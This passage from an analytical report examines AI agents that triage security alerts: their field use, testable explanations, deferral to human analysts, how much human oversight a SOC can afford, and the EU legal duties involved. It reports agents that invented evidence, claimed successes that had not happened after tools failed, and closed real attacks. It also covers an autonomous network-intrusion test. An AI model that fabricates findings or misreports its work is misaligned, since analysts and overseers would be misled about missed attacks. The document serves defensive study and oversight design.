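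In 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. This was often reasonable, because the analysts knew things about the network that the agent could not look up. But anyone who later reads only the closing report will not see the stated uncertainty, which is the most useful clue if the closure was wrong.

The agent's drafts originally reported its search results as text. Analysts would not rely on this text, even though it was correct, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then made the agent's software open the corresponding web page after each lookup and attach a screenshot, which the language model could not have made up because it could only write text. Analysts used the agent for 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks, before the change, and for 47.9% in the last four weeks of the study. Of the 105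 tickets filed after the change, 95 kept at least some of the screenshots.

The researchers conclude that verifiability is the key to adoption. That is plausible, and *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern. Its researchers spent six months building language-model tools with a company's SOC, and saw scepticism give way to regular use as the tools became easier to interpret. But the South Florida comparison is weak, because only three tickets came before the screenshots. Analysts also had time to get used to the agent, and the researchers there later improved the layout of its reports. Many analysts wrote their own instructions for the agent. The median draft under these was 98.2% similar to the final report, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions, but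 analysts who liked the agent may have been more willing to customise it.

A screenshot proves that a result is genuine but not that it is relevant. When the agent wrongly reported password-stealing malware, it had looked up the malware's fingerprint on VirusTotal. An authentic screenshot of that page would only have made the mistake more convincing. Screenshots can also expose mistakes. One analyst noticed from a screenshot that a search had found nothing because the agent had queried only one type of log. The same failure led agents to close real attacks in ALERT-BENCH, but here the analyst could catch it because the query was visible.

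In another mistake that was harder to spot, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. It looked like the genuine addresses in such alerts, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from them. The analyst had to ask where it came from to discover that the agent had invented it. The researchers recorded no fabrications in other tickets, but they could record only those that somebody noticed.

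The researchers estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30–50% of their time per ticket. They timed tickets handled with the agent but had no timings for manual work, so the comparison relies on the analysts' own estimates.

| Analyst | Median time with the agent | Own estimate for manual work | Own estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | About half |
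| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if novel | About 40% |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes per ticket |

The measured times include interruptions, which makes the agent look slower than it was, but analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have picked those it handled well. An earlier test by Banstola and colleagues timed both methods, but on only eight tickets. Two of the researchers split the tickets and processed each one twice, by hand and with the agent. The agent cut the total time by 36%. The saving was 56% when they investigated by hand first and only 4% when they used the agent first, because they already knew the ticket the second time. A reasonable guess from these data is that the agent saves about a third of the time.

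Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so faster closures may also have been less accurate. The people who built the agent also coded the tickets, though they worked from stored logs. The study shows convincingly that experienced analysts will use an agent whose evidence they can inspect, but it cannot show whether they missed fewer attacks.

### A specification that a SOC can test

A SOC that buys or builds an agent should demand explanations it can test, in addition to anything the law requires. The table lists five requirements, using the example of the failed-login alert that turned out to come from a backup script with an expired password. The details are invented.

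| The agent must provide | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for and against the verdict | For: all attempts came from the backup server at the script's scheduled time. Against: the password expired nine days before the failures began. | Check every claim against a stored search result |
| Searches that returned nothing | No successful login to the account from elsewhere, 02:00–04:00, login log | Run the same search for a record known to exist |
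| Missing data | No record of programs running on the backup server | Disconnect a log source and see whether the agent reports it |
| What would change the verdict | Escalate if the script was not due to run | Change that fact in a copy of the evidence and rerun the agent |
| A record for replay | Alert, model version, instructions, queries and raw results | Have someone repeat the investigation from the record |

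Software can do much of the work of checking claims. *ToolFailBench* (2026) compares the values in an agent's answer with what its tools returned, and distinguishes an agent that invents a result from one that ignores a real result. Such a check would have caught the invented web address in South Florida. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) proposes a simple score for a whole explanation:

support = claims that the stored evidence supports ÷ all checkable claims

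Matching names and numbers is not enough to count a claim as supported. "286 failures, followed by a successful login" and "286 failures, with no successful login" contain the same number, but only the first describes a break-in. An explanation with no checkable claims should fail the test rather than receive a perfect score. The agent also needs to do more than reread its explanation and decide whether it sounds plausible, since *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) reports that such general self-review does not improve faithfulness. The paper's method examines each claim separately, tests the doubtful ones with tools, removes those found to be false, and drops or marks as uncertain any it cannot settle.

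An empty search should count as a reason to close an alert only if it could have found something. If the login log for those two hours contains no entries, the lack of a successful login doesn't show that nobody logged in. The agent should report the exact query, log and time window, and confirm that the log contains other entries from the period. Even then, it needs a positive reason to call the activity harmless, such as the script's schedule.

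A triage agent's explanation needs to list missing data separately, because agents often gloss over it. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because a file was unavailable. The study compared three sets of instructions, and human raters marked all 3,600 responses.

| Instructions | Claimed a success that had not happened | Invented details | Gave a useful response |
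|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limitations and claim nothing unsupported | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The problem nearly disappeared with the four-field form, but the wording of the instructions changed too, so either change may explain the improvement. Every task involved a failed tool, so the experiment could not show whether the form makes models too hesitant when their tools work. The rate of false claims also depended on the task. For the three larger models under the basic instructions, it reached 85% when the user insisted on a choice between given answers and was close to zero when the request was neutral. A triage agent that must answer "escalate" or "close" faces a similar forced choice. It should be able to answer that it lacks the data, and the SOC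 should treat that answer as an escalation.

If a SOC asks the agent what would change its verdict, it can test whether the explanation is faithful without access to the model's internals. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor that the model called decisive and checking whether the model then behaves as its reasoning implies. If the agent still closes the alert after someone removes the script from the schedule, the schedule was not the real reason. The SOC should run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. It should also change a fact that the agent did not mention, such as the server's name. If that reverses the verdict, the explanation left out something important.

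The replay record has to preserve the data the agent received, because reputation services revise their ratings and SOCs delete old logs. It also needs the agent's exact instructions, since in South Florida about half the tickets ran under instructions that analysts had written. Another analyst should be able to see the same evidence and continue from there, though replaying the record need not always produce the same wording or verdict. The agent's original verdict and stated uncertainties should stay in the record even when the analyst deletes them from the report. The researchers could count the 26 deleted uncertainties only because they had kept both versions.

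No analyst will read all of this for every alert. During triage, the default view should show only the verdict, the strongest evidence on each side, and anything missing, with the query and raw result one click away. When the agent closes an alert by itself, nobody reads the explanation, but software can still check its claims and look for failed or meaningless searches. Any alert whose closure fails those checks should go back into the queue.

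## Which decisions can people still oversee when alerts arrive by the thousand?

Meaningful oversight takes skill, time and authority as well as the information a good explanation provides. The analyst must be able to recognise an attack and know what is normal on that network. They need enough time to look beyond the agent's summary, and the power to change the outcome by reopening an alert or getting the SOC to stop the agent from closing a whole class of alerts. All four are necessary. An expert with ten seconds per alert can do little but accept the verdict, and even one who has an hour and finds an attack can't correct the verdict without the power to reopen the alert.

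### What 21 shifts of review can cover

Reviewing 10,000 alerts a day at one minute each takes 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. The actual number of shifts is higher because analysts also train and write reports. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that analysts spend 80% of their time on alerts, which raises the total to 26 shifts.

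A minute is also short compared with the times in the South Florida field study, where the three main users had medians of 7.6 to 20.6 minutes per ticket, even with the agent's help. The table therefore uses one minute for approving a verdict and ten for a proper review. It is based on the earlier example, in which the agent escalates 1,000 of 10,000 alerts, including nine of the ten related to attacks. The 300 doubtful alerts and 100 sampled closures are assumptions.

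| Arrangement | What people decide | Reviews a day | Time for each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every verdict | Whether each verdict stands | 10,000 | 1 minute | 167 |
| Review only escalations | Whether each escalated alert is an attack | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 167 |
| Review only doubtful cases | The verdict wherever the agent is unsure | 300 | 10 minutes | 50 |
| Set and audit the closure rules | What the agent may close, and whether a sample of closures was right | 100 | 10 minutes | 17, plus the work on escalated alerts |

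Requiring analysts to approve every verdict is weaker oversight than it sounds, because a minute per alert is only long enough to read the agent's account and agree with it. In Microsoft's phishing trial, 46% of analysts accepted a verdict that wrongly cleared an email, and they had only 25 emails to judge. An analyst approving verdicts all day would have 480. This would take as many analyst hours as skimming the queue without an agent, and the SOC would gain only a record of approvals.

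If analysts review only escalations, they spend the same 167 hours on a tenth of the alerts. They can run their own searches and overrule the agent, which gives them real control over its false alarms but none over the 9,000 alerts it closes. The "resolve-benign" rule in Microsoft's trial has this weakness.

People can also set rules for kinds of alert instead of judging each alert. A SOC might let the agent close failed-login alerts from the backup server if the server's script was due to run, but forbid it to close any alert about administrator rights. Analysts would then reinvestigate a random sample of the closed alerts. If the agent closed one real attack a day, a daily sample of 100 would include that day's attack only about once in 90 days, so the sample's main use is to find kinds of alert that the agent handles badly. This arrangement gives people enough time to oversee the agent,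 but it works only if whoever runs the audit can also change the rules.

Having people review only the alerts that the agent classifies with low confidence is an efficient use of their time only if those are the alerts it is most likely to get wrong.

### When should an agent hand over?

Researchers call it deferral when a system passes a decision to a person. The simplest method uses a threshold. Suppose the agent estimates a probability p that an alert comes from an attack. Closing the alert has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed attack. Escalating it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. Escalating is therefore cheaper when:

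p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply this rule by weighting a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm. This gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, compared with the 50% that many classifiers use by default.

Even a 9% threshold for escalating alerts may be much too high. It is right if a miss creates ten times as much work as a false alarm, which is only an hour and 40 minutes if a false alarm takes an analyst ten minutes. Cleaning up after an intrusion takes far longer, although many attack-related alerts come from scans that lead nowhere. If a miss creates 1,000 times as much work as a false alarm, or about 167 hours, the threshold falls to 0.1%. In the example, 0.1% of all alerts are related to attacks, so an agent that had learned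 nothing about an alert would have to escalate it. It could close an alert only after finding evidence that the activity was harmless.

The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If only 5% of the alerts that a model scores at 0.30 are attacks, calibration replaces 0.30 with 0.05. Chowdhury and Tanvir do this by fitting a curve to alerts with known labels. At a threshold of 0.1%, a SOC would need reliable labels for thousands of alerts to check the agent's estimates, and it rarely has such labels for the alerts it closes.

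In their simulation, costs were much lower with calibrated scores and the 9% threshold, but no analysts took part. They assumed that people shown uncalibrated confidence would escalate only above 70%, so these simulated analysts predictably missed more attacks. They also added a safety rule that escalates any alert with a calibrated probability between 45% and 55%, but it has no effect because the 9% threshold already escalates all of those alerts.

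A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust to how busy the analysts are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) varies the penalty for deferring a case with the experts' current load, since adding a case to a full queue delays the rest. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) deals with a similar problem in fraud detection, where one model flags suspicious cases and a second system distributes them among experts with limited time. The experts there see only flagged cases, so better distribution can't recover a fraud that the first model missed.

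### What learning to defer adds

A system can learn from experience which decisions to hand over to analysts, instead of using a fixed threshold. Jalalvand and colleagues tested this on two public collections of network records, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. Four conventional classifiers gave each alert a priority, from "critical" down to "normal". A second model accepted the priority or deferred the alert to an analyst, and learned from the analyst's corrections. The system also stored each corrected alert and gave later alerts that matched it the corrected priority.

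The simulation covered 12 weeks, with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst who had 48 minutes of each hour for reviews. A review took from one minute for a normal alert to four and a half minutes for a critical one. For comparison, the team also ran the classifiers alone and with a fixed threshold, which accepted a priority if at least three of the four classifiers agreed on it.

The table shows how many critical alerts received the wrong priority. The published comparison for CICIDS2017 covers only about 10% of the alerts, the share that the adaptive system had time to process. The last column gives totals for all alerts, estimated from the accuracy rates that Jalalvand and colleagues report.

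| System | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017, published | CICIDS2017, all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 1,344 | 21 | about 208 |
| Fixed threshold | 1,154 | 21 | about 219 |
| Adaptive deferral | 197 | 0 | about 77 |

On CICIDS2017, the fixed threshold did not help with critical alerts. In all 21 published errors, the alert was rated "normal" both by the classifiers alone and by the threshold system. The threshold system would have deferred those alerts if the classifiers had disagreed, so at least three of the four classifiers must have made the same mistake.

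Adaptive deferral was clearly better, but the figure of "0" makes it look more successful than it was. One analyst ran out of time so often that 90% of the alerts never reached the deferral step, including 205 of the 553 critical ones. Those 205 kept whatever priority the classifiers had given them.

On UNSW-NB15, the system considered 98% of alerts, largely because the researchers exempted those the classifiers rated normal. The exemption was safe because these ratings happened to be right, but a working SOC would have to check many such ratings to know whether they were right.

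The simulated analyst also never made a mistake, because the researchers used the datasets' correct labels as the analyst's answers. They acknowledge that a real analyst's error would stay in the store of corrected alerts. If an analyst wrongly marked an attack as normal, the system would give later matching alerts the same rating without sending them to an analyst.

### Sure and wrong

Deferring uncertain verdicts to people can't help with an attack that the agent labels harmless with high confidence. In the test by Eilertsen and colleagues, a SOC that reviewed only uncertain verdicts would have seen the attack when GPT-5-mini lacked evidence, but not when Gemma 3 lacked it. Raising the required confidence from 90% to 99% makes no difference if the agent also reports 99% confidence when it is wrong.

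Learning doesn't remove the problem, because the system learns only from the alerts that people see. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* calls this selective feedback, because the system's own deferral decisions determine which corrections it receives. If it never defers a confident closure, it gets no corrections for the ones that are wrong. A SOC therefore has to send people a random sample of confident closures. The reviews it uses to audit the closure rules can also serve this purpose.

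### Permission should depend on the consequences

Many frameworks grant an agent more freedom as people come to trust it. Mohsin and colleagues offer a formula to go with their scale of autonomy levels:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R) × (1 − T)

A is the agent's autonomy, C is the task's complexity, R is the task's risk and T is trust in the agent. All four are between 0 and 1. The two λs are weights. Trust rises with good explanations, a good record and low uncertainty.

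The formula lets trust cancel out risk. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the task is to isolate a critical server, with a complexity of 0.4 and the maximum risk of 1. With trust at 0.5, autonomy is 0.65, between levels 2 and 3. With trust at 0.9, it is 0.93, which is level 4, where people mostly audit. The paper's own example of level 2 is more sensible than the formula: the software isolates ordinary machines by itself but waits for an analyst before isolating a critical server. An agent's record is also a poor basis for trust when nobody looks for missed attacks, because an agent that wrongly closes alerts about real attacks will still have a clean record.

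The consequences of a mistake are a better guide. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises defenders to judge automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Three common steps in an investigation differ greatly on these criteria, and also in whether anyone would notice a mistake:

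| | Log query | Closing an alert | Isolating a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Hardly anyone | Potentially the whole organisation | Everyone who uses the server |
| Harm if wrong | Wasted time, or needless access to personal data | An attack continues | A service stops |
| Reversible? | Nothing to reverse | Yes, but the attacker keeps the time gained | Usually, but the lost business remains |
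| Who notices? | Anyone who reads the agent's record | Probably nobody | Users, almost at once |
| Sensible permission | Automatic, with read-only access | Automatic only for kinds of alert that pass regular audits | Automatic for an ordinary laptop, approval for a critical server |

Anyone can reopen a closed alert with a click, but somebody must first suspect that the closure was wrong. Isolations are easier to oversee than closures, partly because there are fewer of them. If the agent proposes five a day, an analyst can spend half an hour on each and use less than half a shift.

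Technical limits can keep an agent from taking harmful actions on a server, but they are poor at preventing it from wrongly closing an alert. Vinay (2025), a Microsoft researcher, explains in the survey *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* that an agent restricted to a fixed list of functions cannot disable a firewall rule if no listed function does so. But the agent can still misread the evidence and choose the wrong permitted function, and the list has to include "close alert" if the agent is to save much work.

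According to DIGIT, the NCSC's guidance on agents distinguishes between systems whose actions people approve beforehand, systems that people monitor and can intervene in, and systems that run without human review. Monitoring is a safeguard for isolations because mistakes produce complaints. It adds almost no protection for closures, because the person monitoring sees 9,000 tickets go past that all look correct.

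### The case for letting agents decide

Advocates of autonomy compare the agent with current practice, in which many alerts go unread. Mohsin and colleagues cite a study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. If analysts chose the remaining 33% at random and judged them all perfectly, they would catch about a third of the attack-related alerts. An agent with a recall of 90% would catch nearly three times as many.

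Analysts start with the alerts that look most serious. But Ndichu and colleagues describe how overloaded analysts skim by severity, rely too much on their tools' scores and suppress whole groups of alerts, which creates blind spots that attackers can exploit. A SOC that closes alerts with a crude rule has already delegated the decision to something less capable than a language model.

In SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026), Mike Nichols of Elastic complains that SOCs hire detectives and use them as "beat cops writing traffic tickets all day long". Elastic, which sells AI agents for this work, wants a queue of only confirmed attacks, with people making the important decisions. Its system asks for human approval before it adds a new detection rule, a decision rare enough for people to examine properly. But if analysts see only confirmed attacks, the agent has already decided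 which alerts to dismiss, and that is the decision that matters most for missed attacks.

The other argument for autonomy is speed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has observed more AI-assisted attacks since September, and that AI makes attackers faster and more persistent, though the weaknesses they exploit are not new.

In a test that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts without human help. The network had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.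 An attack that short could fit into one night, when a SOC has few people on duty.

But the test had no active defenders, so it can't show whether a SOC would have stopped the attack. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The analyst at Yang and colleagues' research centre took three and a half hours to cut off the compromised server, which is slow but faster than the model's best run. An analyst could have interrupted a similar attack if one of its early steps had set off an alert that someone read in time.

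Speed is a good argument for automatic investigation, quick escalation and perhaps automatic isolation of ordinary machines. It is a weaker argument for auto-closure, which does not slow an attacker down and helps only by getting analysts to the real attack sooner. An agent could provide much of that benefit by moving urgent alerts to the front of the queue and leaving the others open.

### The case for keeping people responsible

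Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin reports his reasoning that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a mistaken defensive action can shut down the systems it should protect. A person must therefore weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, except that they cannot reprimand an attacker.

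This argument is strong for isolating servers, but it can't apply to each of 9,000 alert closures a day, because nobody can weigh that many. Making a tier-1 analyst answer for them would only give the SOC someone to blame. A named manager can reasonably answer for the rule that allowed the closures, as long as they know how often it fails and can withdraw it.

The NCSC has not settled the question. Computer Weekly describes the NCSC's vision of agents that find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention, while Chismon says that making autonomous defence safe is an unsolved problem. Information Security Buzz reports that guidance from the NCSC and other agencies recommends starting with low-risk uses and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency. That advice seems right while nobody can measure the failures well.

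Critics also point to local knowledge, such as the South Florida analysts' familiarity with students' network tunnels. Advocates can rightly reply that a SOC should write such facts down for the agent, but some go out of date, and nobody thinks of others, such as the research centre's undocumented scanner, until an alert makes them relevant.

### Who will learn to check the agent?

Many analysts learn the job through tier-1 triage. If agents take over that work, SOCs may eventually have too few people who can tell when an agent is wrong. Both this concern and the promise that analysts will become detectives are forecasts. Neither Microsoft's trial nor the South Florida study tested how well analysts work alone after months of using an agent.

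The nearest evidence is indirect. Newcomers did better in Microsoft's trial, and Bono suspects this was because they handled more phishing every day. If so, a senior analyst who no longer does triage may be a poor choice to audit the agent. Nichols's comparison with the police has the same implication, since detectives usually begin as patrol officers.

Analysts may not learn much about attacks from today's triage, because successful attacks are rare. They also seldom find out when they have wrongly closed an alert, so they learn little from those mistakes. Newcomers do learn what harmless activity looks like on their network, which is local knowledge that the agent lacks.

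A SOC can keep this training without giving newcomers the whole queue. The newcomers could investigate the random sample of closures without seeing the agent's verdicts, so that they practise and correct the agent in the same two shifts a day. The sample would contain almost no attacks, so the SOC would have to mix in alerts from past intrusions and tell the analysts afterwards which ones they missed. Comparing results from quarter to quarter would show whether their skill is declining.

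## Which laws and standards require oversight or explanation?

None of the main EU laws in force in December 2026 requires a person to review every alert that a triage agent closes. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has detailed rules on oversight and explanation, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk and don't apply yet. Cybersecurity law already requires many organisations to detect attacks and report serious ones quickly, and it holds their management responsible whether an analyst or an agent closed the alert.

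### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, which known circumstances create risks, and how to collect and read its logs. Article 13 does not specify which accuracy measure to use, so a provider could publish a figure such as the share of correct closures, which looks excellent even when an agent misses many attacks.

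Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The safeguards must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Overseers are also expected to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since almost half the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial accepted a false clearance even though they knew the agent's error rates.

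Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, and tell employees before it uses such a system at work.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.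 Replacing an agent's language model could well count as a significant change, because the choice of model strongly affects how many attacks the agent misses.

Providers and deployers of any triage agent, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus softened this duty, so they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level.

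### Is a triage agent high-risk?

Annex III of the EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also exclude these components, and state that the infrastructure entry covers only operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was still consulting on them in July 2026.

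The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an example very close to a triage agent, a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks, identifies suspicious activity and alerts security staff. The Commission puts it outside the high-risk category because it serves only cybersecurity and works independently of the equipment that runs the grid.

The answer is less clear for an agent that can act on such equipment. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. An agent that wrongly disconnects a power station's control server might fit the second part, but recital 55 suggests that it is not a safety component if its only purpose is cybersecurity. The Commission's examples class the detection of anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports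 decisions about shutdowns, but not when an operator checks the anomalies and the system only adds information to that operator's decision. These two cases are hard to separate, so the examples do not settle the matter.

AI systems can also qualify as high-risk separately under Annex I. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidance on Annex I lists cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope. This matters to a manufacturer that builds security AI into a regulated product, but has little relevance to a SOC that monitors office computers.

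A triage agent is more likely to become high-risk by monitoring employees. Annex III includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, and the European Commission counts "employee risk profiling" as an example. It excludes systems that serve exclusively to protect property and company assets. An agent that flags an employee's unusual downloads so that the SOC can stop data theft should therefore be outside the category. If the employer also intends to use those flags for appraisals or disciplinary decisions, the exclusion no longer applies.

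Analysts are also employees, and Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks to employees according to individual behaviour or personal traits. The draft guidelines count reliability metrics and performance ratings among these. A system that learns which analysts judge which alerts best and assigns alerts accordingly could therefore be high-risk, even if the agent that investigates the alerts is not. Allocating alerts by availability or formal qualification would be legally safer, but might send some to less suitable analysts.

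Adding a human approver does not change the classification, which depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts systems that perform only minor tasks within an Annex III use, such as preparing material for a person's assessment. An agent that only gathers evidence might qualify, but the Commission says a system that produces a specific recommendation does not. A system also cannot qualify if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate aspects such as their reliability or behaviour. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting one high-risk system into several agents, because the Commission would assess their combined purpose.

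### What cybersecurity law requires

The NIS2 Directive mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. National laws implementing it must require these organisations to manage cybersecurity risks and handle incidents. Their management bodies must approve and oversee these measures, and can be held liable for failures.

Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets out the details for certain digital businesses, including cloud companies and firms that run security operations for others. Three of its provisions bear directly on triage:

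- Monitoring must be automated where feasible, and must minimise both false positives and false negatives.
- An alarm must lead to a "qualified and appropriate response" in good time.
- The business must assess suspicious events by criteria it has set in advance, and reassess them when new information appears.

The regulation thus encourages automation and does not require a person to make the assessment. But a SOC that counts only false alarms cannot show that it minimises missed attacks, and most of the practitioners whom Vermeer and colleagues interviewed judged their rules by false alarms alone. The third provision is also difficult for an agent that decides by its own judgement. The SOC should write down what justifies closing an alert, and be able to find and reopen closed alerts if, for example, it later learns that an address belonged to an attacker.

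Since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms have followed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of NIS2's rules on risk management and reporting. Firms must detect anomalies promptly, set alert thresholds, notify the staff who respond to incidents, and regularly test their detection mechanisms. Technical standards under DORA also require firms to prioritise alerts so that they can handle incidents during and outside working hours, and to record and evaluate anomalous activity "automatically or manually".

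Those last words allow an agent to do the evaluation. The duty to test is harder to satisfy. An agent that decides which alerts staff see is effectively part of the detection mechanism, so a bank that tests only its detection rules has not tested the step where an attack may be missed. This is an interpretation, since DORA doesn't mention triage agents, but I expect a supervisor would find it reasonable.

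Both laws set deadlines for serious incidents. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds another when an incident compromises personal data.

| Law | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, final report a month after that notification |
| DORA | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, final report a month after the intermediate one |
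| GDPR | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | Missing details as they become available |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate omnibus that would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and create a single reporting point. A SOC should check the current text before relying on the table.

A wrongly closed alert probably does not trigger these reporting deadlines. Under a recital of Regulation 2024/2690, an organisation becomes aware of a significant incident when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. European data protection authorities use a similar test. If an agent mistakes an intrusion for a backup, the organisation has no such certainty. The position is less clear if the agent writes "data theft likely" in its notes and then closes the alert because of a software fault, since none of the three laws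 specifies whether a machine's conclusion counts as the organisation's knowledge.

The organisation may still be liable for failing to detect the attack. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach alone does not prove that security was inappropriate under the GDPR, but that the organisation holding the data must prove that its security was appropriate. An organisation can offer evidence of this if it regularly tested whether its agent closed alerts correctly, but not if it trusted the agent only because nobody had complained.

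### When a verdict leads to action against a person

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Closing an alert rarely has such effects, and locking an employee's account for an hour usually doesn't either. Freezing a customer's bank account or dismissing an employee for suspected data theft may well have them. The organisation then needs an exception, such as explicit consent or a law that authorises the decision, and must provide safeguards for the person. If it relies on consent or a contract, the safeguards must allow the person to obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

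Clicking to approve an automated decision does not exempt it from Article 22 of the GDPR. Guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome. The Court of Justice went further in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, holding that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on the score. By the same logic, an agent's verdict that an employee stole data could itself be an automated decision if the employer routinely acts on such verdicts.

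People subject to these decisions can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court required an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must therefore be faithful to how the decision was made. A paragraph that the language model writes after reaching its verdict may not be, even if it is easy to understand.

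### What official guidance recommends

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. It recommends defining who oversees an AI system, documenting how they do it, and keeping the means to override or deactivate the system. It also distinguishes between transparency (what happened), explainability (how the system reached a decision) and interpretability (what the output means in its context). An agent's query log mainly provides transparency. Under the framework, the organisation decides which outputs a person must review.

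NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's cybersecurity framework to AI, including AI used for defence. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft in December. According to the lawyers Farmer and Abutouq, the profile emphasises human oversight of actions that AI takes or influences. Its treatment of agents is unfinished, and in a May discussion paper NIST (2026) considers adding a separate section on agentic AI, which would cover misuse of privileges, unintended use of tools and the difficulty of human oversight.

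In their joint guidance, the NCSC and other agencies are more cautious about what to delegate, and prefer low-risk and reversible uses. None of this guidance is binding by itself, but a contract can make it binding, and an organisation that ignored it may find it harder to argue that its measures were appropriate.

### A bank's agent closes the wrong alert

Suppose at 02:10 on a Thursday, a service account at a bank in the EU begins copying an unusual amount of data from a customer database. The triage agent takes this for a backup and closes the alert. At 09:00 the following Monday, the police tell the bank that someone is selling its customers' records. Analysts confirm the intrusion by noon, and at 13:00 the bank classifies the incident as major. Under DORA's criteria, malicious access that may lead to data loss is normally enough for an incident to count as major.

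The bank's first DORA report is due by 17:00 on Monday. If the bank files it at that time, the intermediate report is due by 17:00 on Thursday. The GDPR notification is due by noon on Thursday, and the bank must also inform customers without undue delay if the breach puts them at high risk. If the bank became aware on Monday, the four days before that do not make these reports late, but they will still matter when the bank explains why it did not detect the theft.

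The AI Act adds little here. Banking is not among the sectors in the critical infrastructure entry, and the agent was not evaluating employees. The records that the bank needs come mostly from other laws:

| Record | Basis |
|---|---|
| Logs of the server and the account, protected against tampering | DORA's technical standards |
| When the unusual copying occurred, when the bank detected it, and what type of activity it was | DORA's technical standards |
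| The incident, its root cause and the follow-up | DORA, Article 17 |
| The facts, effects and remedies of the data breach | GDPR, Article 33 |
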